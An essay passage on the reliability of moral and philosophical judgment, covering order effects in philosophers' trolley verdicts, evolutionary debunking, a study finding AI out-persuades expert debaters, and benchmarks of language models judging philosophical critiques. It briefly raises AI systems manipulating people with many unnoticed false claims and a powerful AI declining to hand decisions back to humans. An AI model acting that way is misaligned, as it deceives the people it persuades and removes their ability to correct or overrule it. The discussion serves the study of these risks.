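The researchers then asked participants whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases also favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70 percent against 28. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29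 percent. Schwitzgebel concluded that skill in philosophy lies less in applying principles consistently than in finding principles to justify verdicts after the fact.

These philosophers may have answered carelessly, or never formed a view about trolleys. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both possibilities on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case.

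On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. Push's average barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. Of the participants who saw Switch first, 24 percent gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who saw it second. So, sampling error aside, the order must have determined whether at least a fifth of participants rated the cases the same.

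The wording of the options had an even larger effect on answers. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Across this and a similar scenario, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent when they were described in terms of people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

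Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced these effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, were swayed as much as the rest, and instructions to reflect did not reduce the effects either. Among the 99 ethics specialists in one comparison, the share who rated the two trolley cases alike ranged from 26 to 56 percent depending on the order of the cases, compared with 42 to 52 percent among other philosophers. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that ethicists are more easily swayed.

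The most damaging result of 2012 did not replicate. In the 2015 experiment, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. The choice of cases did affect philosophers' views on another principle. Among those who saw a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, 32 percent later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who saw Push. The evidence that irrelevant factors change verdicts on cases is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they change philosophers' principles.

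### How far the experiments reach

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five framing effects in a preregistered study. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five survivors than when it mentioned the fisherman's death, but the wording had no significant effect on philosophers. Philosophers were affected by the deaths-or-survivors framing that Schwitzgebel and Cushman had used. Across all five scenarios, framing had a somewhat larger effect on laypeople, but the difference was not significant. Wiegmann conceded in the discussion that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though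 he would bet on it replicating.

The effects might also be more rational than they look. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer the safe programme, and someone who reads the death count as a minimum has a good reason to gamble. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person saw, since the wording was the same. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those typical of the wording they had seen first.

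A larger doubt is whether answering a questionnaire alone for a minute resembles doing philosophy. Philosophers spend years on a paper and then face critics who are looking for mistakes. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that we can partly defend the claim that philosophers are experts if we separate the practices that make up philosophical inquiry. Earlier research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite gives this some support. Philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. But an argument in ethics usually needs a verdict on some case as a premise, and skill at drawing conclusions from that verdict does not make it right.

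Debate might also cancel out order effects, because different people meet the cases in different orders, but not if a whole profession met them in the same order. In the discussion of Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that this may have happened with a variant of the trolley problem in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five. Moral philosophers widely accept diverting the trolley there, but they first encountered the loop after the ordinary Switch case. When Otsuka gave students a bridge case like Push and then a loop version of it, most of those who offered an opinion in a show of hands thought it wrong to kill the one. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between case order and the author's view. Both pieces of evidence are thin, so it is still unclear whether the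 published literature contains this bias.

### Values that evolution may have shaped

An experiment on order effects can only reveal inconsistency, so it cannot detect a moral mistake that everyone makes every time. Evolutionary debunking arguments are about mistakes of this sort. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains these arguments with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

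According to the debunking argument, natural selection works like the pill. It shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally correct. For example, parents who cared far more about their own children than about strangers would have left more descendants even if all children matter equally. If this explains why we have our values, having them is no evidence that they are correct.

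Dale and Saad apply this to alignment. On the most ambitious version of the argument, our values are deeply mistaken and beyond repair, so nobody can make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment, which the argument also discredits. Dale and Saad add that an AI might change its own values after encountering such an argument, even if the argument is wrong.

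The main reply to the debunking argument is that it would also cast doubt on our eyesight and our ability to reason, since evolution produced those too. Anyone who makes the argument is relying on that ability to reason. Debunkers can answer that accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive, while accurate moral beliefs had no such clear advantage. But mathematicians seem to know a great deal about infinite sets, even though being right about them never helped our ancestors have more children. So people can evidently use an ability that evolved for one purpose to discover truths that never mattered to survival. Mathematicians can find their mistakes by checking proofs, though, and ethics has no method as good for finding mistakes.

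Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe. More limited versions avoid this problem. Some philosophers use them against egoism but not against impartial concern for everyone, and others use them against favouring our own species. If that preference is no longer justified, developers have no view on how much an AI's interests should count compared with a human's.

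The philosopher Sharon Street responds to the debunking argument by giving up moral truths that are independent of us. On her view, constructivism, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from our attitudes. A different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts, so evolution cannot have led us away from them. Constructivism does not solve the problem with order effects, however. If the right answer depends on the conclusions our attitudes lead to, it matters that those conclusions change with the order in which we consider dilemmas. Horvath similarly told a reader who did not think intuitions were evidence of moral truth that biases can also prevent people from finding out what they are committed to.

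### Human safety problems

Dai worries mainly about what will happen to human values. His "human safety problems" include a human version of distributional shift. People formed their values in a limited range of conditions, and those values may give poor answers or none outside that range.

For example, we usually think it is fine to do something to someone who consents beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. This rule works because most things that happen to people leave their desires roughly as they were. If a technology could rewrite desires, it could make anyone glad of anything, even the corruption of their own values, so being glad afterwards would no longer be evidence that the change was good.

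Dai also thinks that people take moral positions partly to compete for status. They gain approval by holding the views their group admires, and may gain more by holding them more strictly than their neighbours. If so, someone who sincerely believes they are working out what is right may mostly be working out what will earn respect, and a society with more time to think could use it to compete harder for status.

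None of the experiments above tested this idea, although philosophers who choose principles to fit their verdicts would be well equipped to compete for status. Such competition does not have to corrupt reasoning. Mathematicians also compete for status, and their subject is in excellent shape because an unknown mathematician can prevail over a famous one by finding an error in a proof. Competition is more dangerous where the audience cannot tell who is right. Academic philosophy is somewhere in between, because philosophers can make their names by refuting a celebrated argument, but only if their colleagues accept the refutation.

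### How easily people change their minds

People can also be vulnerable to bad arguments from others, and AI systems are now better at changing minds than the best human debaters researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

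| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions | 9.7 |

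The AI systems beat every group, including random laypeople by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1. The coaching tool had let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

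The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

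Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new chance to give after about four and a half months.

The study measured how far people's views moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction. Someone persuaded by a good argument scores the same as someone persuaded by a bad one. The topics were policy questions, so the results do not show whether a chatbot could change a person's view of consciousness or population ethics, let alone their basic values. Participants also heard from only one persuader at a time, whereas in a dispute that matters to them, people may hear both sides or have their own AI check for mistakes.

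The finding about inaccurate claims is the most worrying for Dai's purposes. Participants could not pick out the false claims during the conversation, even on subjects they could look up later, such as hospital waiting times. They could not check a claim that a certain kind of program cannot suffer by looking it up. A persuasive system is also much easier to build than a philosophically reliable one, because a developer can measure persuasion in fifteen minutes by asking people to rate their views on a slider.

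### What people seem to know anyway

The case against human judgment goes too far if it treats beliefs as unreliable just because they cannot be tested directly. People seem to know many things that they cannot check this way. Nobody has observed another person's experiences, yet it would be absurd to doubt that other people feel pain. Nor can anyone revisit the past to confirm that it happened. Most of us are more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than of any theory that explains why. A sceptic who insisted on direct tests would have to give up much of science along with ethics.

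The trolley experiments partly support this reply. The order of the cases hardly changed judgments about Push but changed those about Switch a lot. People may react fairly dependably to some moral questions and less so to others. But the questions that advanced AI raises are unfamiliar, and Dai's critics would need to show that our reactions to them are more like our reactions to Push than to Switch.

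Moral reasoning has also corrected serious errors, including the acceptance of slavery. Arguments from consistency can do this without a complete theory of ethics. A person who thinks that suffering matters in one group and cannot explain why it should not matter in another has a reason to change their mind. Some debunking arguments also use human reasoning to correct a human bias, such as those that trace our indifference to animals back to evolution. A philosopher and a psychologist discovered that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' verdicts. People can evidently find some of their own faults, but the order effects persisted even among philosophers who already knew about the earlier experiments and the dilemmas.

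That last claim needs care, because the 2015 study compared philosophers by how familiar they were with the dilemmas and did not train anyone to resist the effect. Knowing about a bias may not help much without practice at avoiding it.

### More time or a better judge

Whether unreliability is a reason to slow down depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time. Collecting more opinions therefore improves a group's answer only if its members are right more often than not.

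A larger and longer discussion could remove most order effects, as long as people don't all start from the same case. An evolved bias pushes everyone in the same direction, so another century of human discussion might only make people more confident. Real debates can do better than votes, since one person with a good argument can change the majority's mind. But this requires people to find good arguments more convincing than bad ones, and the persuasion study gives some reason to doubt that they do.

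The 2015 results suggest that time alone is not enough, although a 15-second delay can't show that 15 years of thought would be useless. Schwitzgebel and Cushman thought it might work better to change how people encounter a choice, or to train them with feedback. Feedback is hard to get in philosophy because nobody can tell the trainees which answers were right. A slowdown would therefore do more good if people used it to improve the conditions under which they reason, and Dai wants humanity to correct its own failings first.

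The same unreliability lowers the standard that an AI has to beat, but it does not show that any particular AI is good enough to be handed the decisions. People trust chess programs over their own judgment because the programs win. To choose a philosophical adviser, they would have to assess its conclusions with the judgment they have learned to distrust, and a fluent system could convince them whether or not it was right.

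If both options are uncertain, slowing down has the advantage that people can still hand the decision to an AI later, while a powerful AI that already has it may not give it back. This advantage disappears if humans would do something irreversible during the delay that an AI with better reasoning could have talked them out of.

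## Whether AI systems can be trusted to do philosophy

AI systems learn philosophy mostly from what people have written and from how people rate their answers. Whether to trust them depends on how much of philosophical reasoning they can learn that way. Dai expects them to miss important parts. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why by dividing philosophical reasoning into three activities.

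### Proposing, judging and updating

Philosophers propose ideas, arguments and objections, and they judge the ones that already exist. What they hear along the way also changes them, so that later they propose and judge differently. Dai calls this last activity updating a hidden state. One way to write the process down is

$$x_t \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_t = J(x_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = U(h_t, x_t, s_t),$$

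where $h_t$ is a philosopher's state of mind at step $t$, $x_t$ is the argument she proposes, $s_t$ is her judgment of it, and $U$ turns her old state of mind into the new one.

Suppose a philosopher thinks that two identical copies of a happy mind are worth twice as much as one. A colleague describes a computer that runs a happy mind on wires twice as thick as necessary. Splitting every wire lengthwise would produce two computers running the same mind, so the colleague asks whether the original already counted double. She publishes a reply and keeps her view. But for years afterwards she distrusts arguments that depend on counting minds, and this affects which objections occur to her and which she takes seriously. A model can learn from the colleague's argument and her verdict on it, which are both in her paper, but the paper contains nothing about her distrust.

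Dai grants that judging may not be too hard to learn, since a model can train on many arguments along with people's opinions of them. He thinks the other two activities are very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning, because there is too little training data on how people come up with new ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state.

A developer might train a model to judge arguments and then have a computer search for the ones the model rates highest. Dai thinks this might work, but he sees no reason to be confident that it would avoid disaster, especially in the long run. It could fail if good arguments are rare among the candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and the model accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, it will accept 900 good arguments and 49,950 bad ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the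 accepted arguments will be good. If one candidate in ten were good, that figure would be 67 percent. Even a fairly accurate judge is therefore not much use without someone who is good at proposing arguments.

Since Dai wrote this in 2019, language models have learned to propose arguments as well as rate them, and they can write themselves long notes that work a little like a state of mind. It is no longer plausible that machine learning can't capture these activities at all, so the question is how well models perform them.

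### Hands with six fingers

By early 2024, image models such as Stable Diffusion could produce beautiful landscapes, but they often drew hands with four or six fingers, or with two thumbs. Dai used this example in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* to warn that an AI can be very good at most things and strikingly bad at one. He listed the explanations people had given for the bad hands and checked whether they also applied to philosophy.

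| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples in the training data | Scarce, since most hands are small and blurry | Scarce, among many poor ones |
| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Producing more good examples | Quick, by taking photographs | Slow |
| Explicit understanding of the subject | Good | Poor |
| Recognising a bad result | Easy for almost anyone | Hard |

The first two rows list the reasons hands were difficult to generate in 2024, and the other three list the reasons Dai expected developers to solve the problem eventually. Philosophy has both of the difficulties in the first two rows and none of the advantages in the other three.

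A commenter asked Dai which of two things he meant by a lack of good examples. Good philosophy might exist and be recognisable but take a lot of work to collect, or people might be so unsure what good philosophy is that there is nothing to collect. Dai said he was unsure and gave some weight to both. In the first case, a funder could pay philosophers to select good examples for training. In the second, the philosophers would first need a better idea of what to select, which is the problem metaphilosophy is meant to solve.

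Another commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people are more sensitive to mistakes in hands. Dai answered that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would draw such deformed hands, so the models' abilities really were uneven. But the commenter's suggestion is worrying if it is even partly right, because mistakes in philosophy may also be hard to notice. A reader can go through an essay with one false premise and find nothing odd about it, just as a viewer can overlook a slightly impossible shadow in a landscape.

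Dai later added that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot, but that leading models still could not count the fingers in an existing picture. When he showed them an image with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and GPT-4o answered twelve. Ten is right for almost every pair of hands, so three of the models apparently gave the usual answer without examining the image closely enough. A model that did the same with ethics would give sensible answers to familiar questions and fail on the strange ones that Dai cares about.

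### Training without an answer key

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually ask people to rate its answers, then adjust it to produce more of what the raters liked. This makes the model more accurate only where the raters can recognise accuracy. Suppose raters approve of 70 percent of plainly explained correct answers and 80 percent of eloquently explained wrong ones. Training will then favour the eloquent wrong answers, even though nobody wanted this and every rater tried to be fair.

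This problem mostly doesn't arise in mathematics, where a program can compare a numerical answer with the right one or check each step of a formal proof. Developers can therefore reward a model for being right, regardless of how convincing it sounds. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) observes that models trained to reason at length have improved rapidly on tasks with this kind of feedback.

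In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the correction addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But if the hardest tier had errors at about that rate, a perfect solver would still have scored more than 50 percent in 2025, so most of the rise must be real.

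Mathematicians could find mistakes in their own answer key and agree on how to fix them because they have a method for checking answers. If 42 percent of an answer key for population ethics were wrong, philosophers would have no agreed way to identify the errors.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues against using people's actual moral opinions as the answer key for AI systems by comparing this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases would give different verdicts depending on the order of the cases, as the philosophers do.

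### What people's approval measures

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of AI moral advice. It compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another of the team's studies, people slightly preferred an AI model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

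The study measured how readers "perceived" the advice, as the paper's title says, because nobody had an independent list of the right answers to the 50 dilemmas. Developers train chatbots to maximise roughly the same thing, so GPT-4o would be likely to do well whether or not it had good moral judgment. Scientific American described the raters as recruited online, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

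Style may account for much of the preference. In an earlier experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, people compared ten pairs of answers about why certain actions were wrong or acceptable, with one answer in each pair written by a university student and the other by GPT-4. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the apparent moral superiority of GPT-4's answers to their style. If that is right, an editor could have given the students' answers much of the same advantage without changing the moral views in them.

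### Knowing a theory and knowing whether it is true

Some tests avoid relying on approval by asking questions that have answers. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), for instance, made a dataset of such questions about Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains \$1,000. The other is opaque and contains \$1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

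If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the opaque box receive \$990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes average \$11,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because your choice is evidence about what the predictor did. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and taking both will always get you \$1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

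A model can be right or wrong about what each theory recommends, but there is no agreed answer on whether it should follow that recommendation. Cooper and colleagues include the 2024 dataset among those that test either factual knowledge of theories or which approach a model prefers. A high score on the factual questions shows that a model understands the debate, and its preference shows which side it takes, but neither result shows that this side is right.

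Philosophy of law presents the same difficulty. Judges who read the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions if they disagree about what law is, so Zheng, Lee and colleagues built the benchmark LePhilBench in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026). Its two tasks test how well a model understands legal philosophy and how well it applies that philosophy in legal reasoning. A model could do both perfectly for every theory of law and still not help a judge who wants to know which theory is correct.

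### Judging arguments

Cooper and colleagues tried to get closer to philosophical competence by asking models to assess arguments instead of conclusions. The idea is that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection to it is good. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. People rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether it attacked a central part of the text and whether the attack succeeded, and also gave it an overall score.

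In one paper, four people separately rated all 52 critiques in a sample, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters mostly agreed about how strong a critique was, even when they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is probably the best evidence that philosophy can have something like an answer key, at least for single steps in an argument. But there were very few raters, and the paper concedes that others might have produced different results.

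Cooper and colleagues compared models with the main human rater on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model's error on a pair was 0 if it ranked the two critiques in the same order as the human. If it reversed the order, its error was the gap between the human's two scores, so mistakes about nearly equal critiques added little error. The results for some of OpenAI's models show a clear improvement over two years.

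| Model | Version from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

GPT-5 was the best of the models tested, but it matched one person's ratings of critiques less closely than a second person did. On 209 critiques that two people had rated, the second person's ratings differed from the first's by 0.139 on a combined measure, and GPT-5's by 0.208. The paper concludes that top models were beginning to approach expert performance. These scores may overstate the models' judgement, because long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong in this dataset and AI-written ones were more often weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising who wrote what.

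One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes is an example of such a failure. The model had to consider a text that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is bad because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person could accept it while thinking that she is wrong about everything. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

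Three people gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and, in a well-organised analysis, praised it for finding a fundamental flaw. A reader who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to doubt this analysis. Cooper and colleagues found that examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some failures like this.

Letting the models think for longer hardly helped. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. If so, the training behind much of the recent progress in mathematics does little for philosophy. But the newer models in the table still judged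 arguments better, perhaps because they had improved in other ways. So Dai could be right to doubt that gains in mathematics carry over to philosophy, even if models keep getting better at philosophy.

### Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested language models on both proposing and judging counterexamples. It started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, and another revised the definition to deal with it. They repeated this process, which philosophers have used since Plato.

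The models sometimes produced good counterexamples. Against the definition of a game, one suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game. But five philosophically trained people accepted, on average, only 32 percent of 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5, while Opus itself accepted 60 percent. For example, Opus agreed that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said it isn't.

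The paper's counts imply that human raters rejected 90 percent of the counterexamples Opus rejected, but accepted only 47 percent of those it accepted. A person could therefore use Opus to throw out bad counterexamples, but would still have to check the ones it accepted.

The people often disagreed with each other too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. Opus therefore agreed with the majority about as well as people agreed with each other, though it was too generous.

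Longer chains did not produce better definitions. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds, and then its ratings levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48 percent to 9 percent. Some decline is natural, since a better definition has fewer counterexamples, but the revisions mostly added lists of special cases. It made no difference whether the models saw the whole history of a chain or only the latest definition.

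This last result is relevant to Dai's hidden state. A philosopher who has watched six definitions of a concept fail might suspect that they share a mistake, and look for a different kind of definition. The models that saw the history did not benefit from it. However, Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play the game under the same conditions, so people might also produce long lists of exceptions in an afternoon. Human philosophers have improved their analyses of concepts such as causation, but over much longer periods.

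The newest model in either study is Claude Opus 4.5, and developers have released several stronger ones since. The latest models may not make the same mistakes, because mathematics scores improved enormously over a similar period. But no result comparable to the FrontierMath one shows that philosophical ability has kept up.

### Whether anyone would notice

Critics of Dai expect AI systems to become competent at philosophy without any special effort. In the discussion of his comparison with hands, a commenter asked why training on the existing philosophical literature, combined with human ratings, wouldn't be enough. The commenter also thought that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would not voluntarily give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it were known to be bad at mathematics.

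This is partly right, because people do stop using tools that obviously fail. But incompetence at philosophy is less obvious than a wrong sum, as the analysis of Aunt Dahlia shows. The commenter recognised this and suggested that Dai must then be worried that we can't tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looks good. The commenter objected that this problem isn't specific to philosophy, since an AI could also recommend a bad economic policy that looks good, and thought it would be more productive to work on the general problem of rewarding AI systems for being honest and competent.

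Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but he thought philosophical incompetence could lead to worse outcomes. One was the failure of OpenAI's plan, then called "superalignment", to have AI systems help align more powerful ones. Another was that technology would keep advancing faster than people's wisdom about how to use it, until some people could lock in their current values and did so to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology. He also feared that AI systems optimised for persuasion would manipulate people with bad philosophical arguments. He answered many of the commenter's other questions by saying that he was uncertain, and that the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

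The reply about economics makes Dai's case depend on lock-in. If people can still reverse their philosophical mistakes after advanced AI arrives, they are not very different from a bad tax policy. A better answer to the commenter's proposal is that an honest AI with bad philosophical judgment would sincerely give us bad advice. Solving the general problem of honesty would give us AI systems that tell us what they really think, and for many subjects that would be enough. Cooper and colleagues note that where the criteria for truth are uncontroversial, a powerful, aligned AI can in principle reach correct judgments without further human oversight.

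### What evolution suggests

Humans are the most natural example of unplanned philosophical competence. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that our ancestors were selected for reproduction, not for answering Newcomb's problem correctly. That selection favoured general intelligence, and philosophical ability followed. Developers who build superintelligence might get philosophical ability in the same way. They might even do better than evolution, which had no goal, because they want AI systems that think clearly about important subjects.

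This argument assumes that humans have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they do, and gives the example of knowing that the external world is real. Someone might object that people know about morality only because moral facts depend on their own attitudes, which an AI doesn't share. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this can't explain how people know anything about the nature of time or whether God exists, and that an AI could still find out what people's attitudes are.

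An AI might also lack something that philosophy requires. For example, a mind that has never felt pain may be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. A second reply is that if philosophy requires consciousness, people could build conscious AI systems to do it. The first reply is weaker than it seems, because a model can learn to agree with a sentence about pain without understanding why it is true, and copying people's views doesn't help on questions where people are wrong.

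Bentham's Bulldog is cautious about how much the comparison with evolution proves, because better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. An AI with the wrong starting points would then end up with consistent but mistaken beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of perhaps 60 percent that the world could in principle build an AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Based on personal impression rather than measurement, the blogger also rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of PhD students.

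Human history also gives Dai some support. Human intelligence, the one kind of general intelligence we can examine, evolved to be far better at physics and engineering than at ethics. Humans went from horse-drawn carts to the moon landing in a few generations, while professional philosophers still disagree about whether it is right to push one person in front of a boxcar to save several others. If AI systems acquire philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, as humans did, they may have the same imbalance at a much higher level of ability. They could then be better at philosophy than any human and still not good enough at it to handle the technology they invent.

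### If philosophy is a science like the others

Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, would question whether the imbalance is as deep as it looks. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises his view that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. On this view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and its methods overlap with theirs. Its progress comes from small contributions by thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than from a few visionaries.

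According to the post, this would mean that AI systems able to carry out the methods of the natural and formal sciences should also be able to carry out the overlapping methods of philosophy. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a philosophical problem at once, as they could in other sciences. The post nevertheless says Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. It quotes Dai's 2023 remark that the methods of science and philosophy don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

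A reply to the post objected that philosophy has nothing like the formal theories for mathematics and science, but this may not matter much for automation. Developers trained language models to do mathematics without programming in a formal theory of how mathematicians find proofs. They needed a way to tell whether an answer was right. Another reply came closer to the real difficulty by describing philosophy as a subject in which it is unusually easy to get stuck in wrong answers.

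Williamson's claim is also compatible with AI systems transforming philosophy many years after they transform the other sciences. Sciences differ in how quickly they correct mistakes. A programmer can test an idea in seconds, while someone who studies human ageing may wait decades for a result. If philosophy is a science, it could still be one of the slowest. His view gives a reason to expect that AI will eventually do philosophy well if it can do every other science well, but not to expect both at the same time.

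Academic philosophers have begun to argue about this. In August 2026, the philosopher Dan Kaufman complained in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that colleagues who use AI in their research treat philosophy as a way to accumulate truths. He thinks philosophy has never worked that way, and that theories return after everyone thought they had been refuted. He sees it as closer to literature, in which it matters who is speaking, and thinks that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose human feelings that AI lacks.

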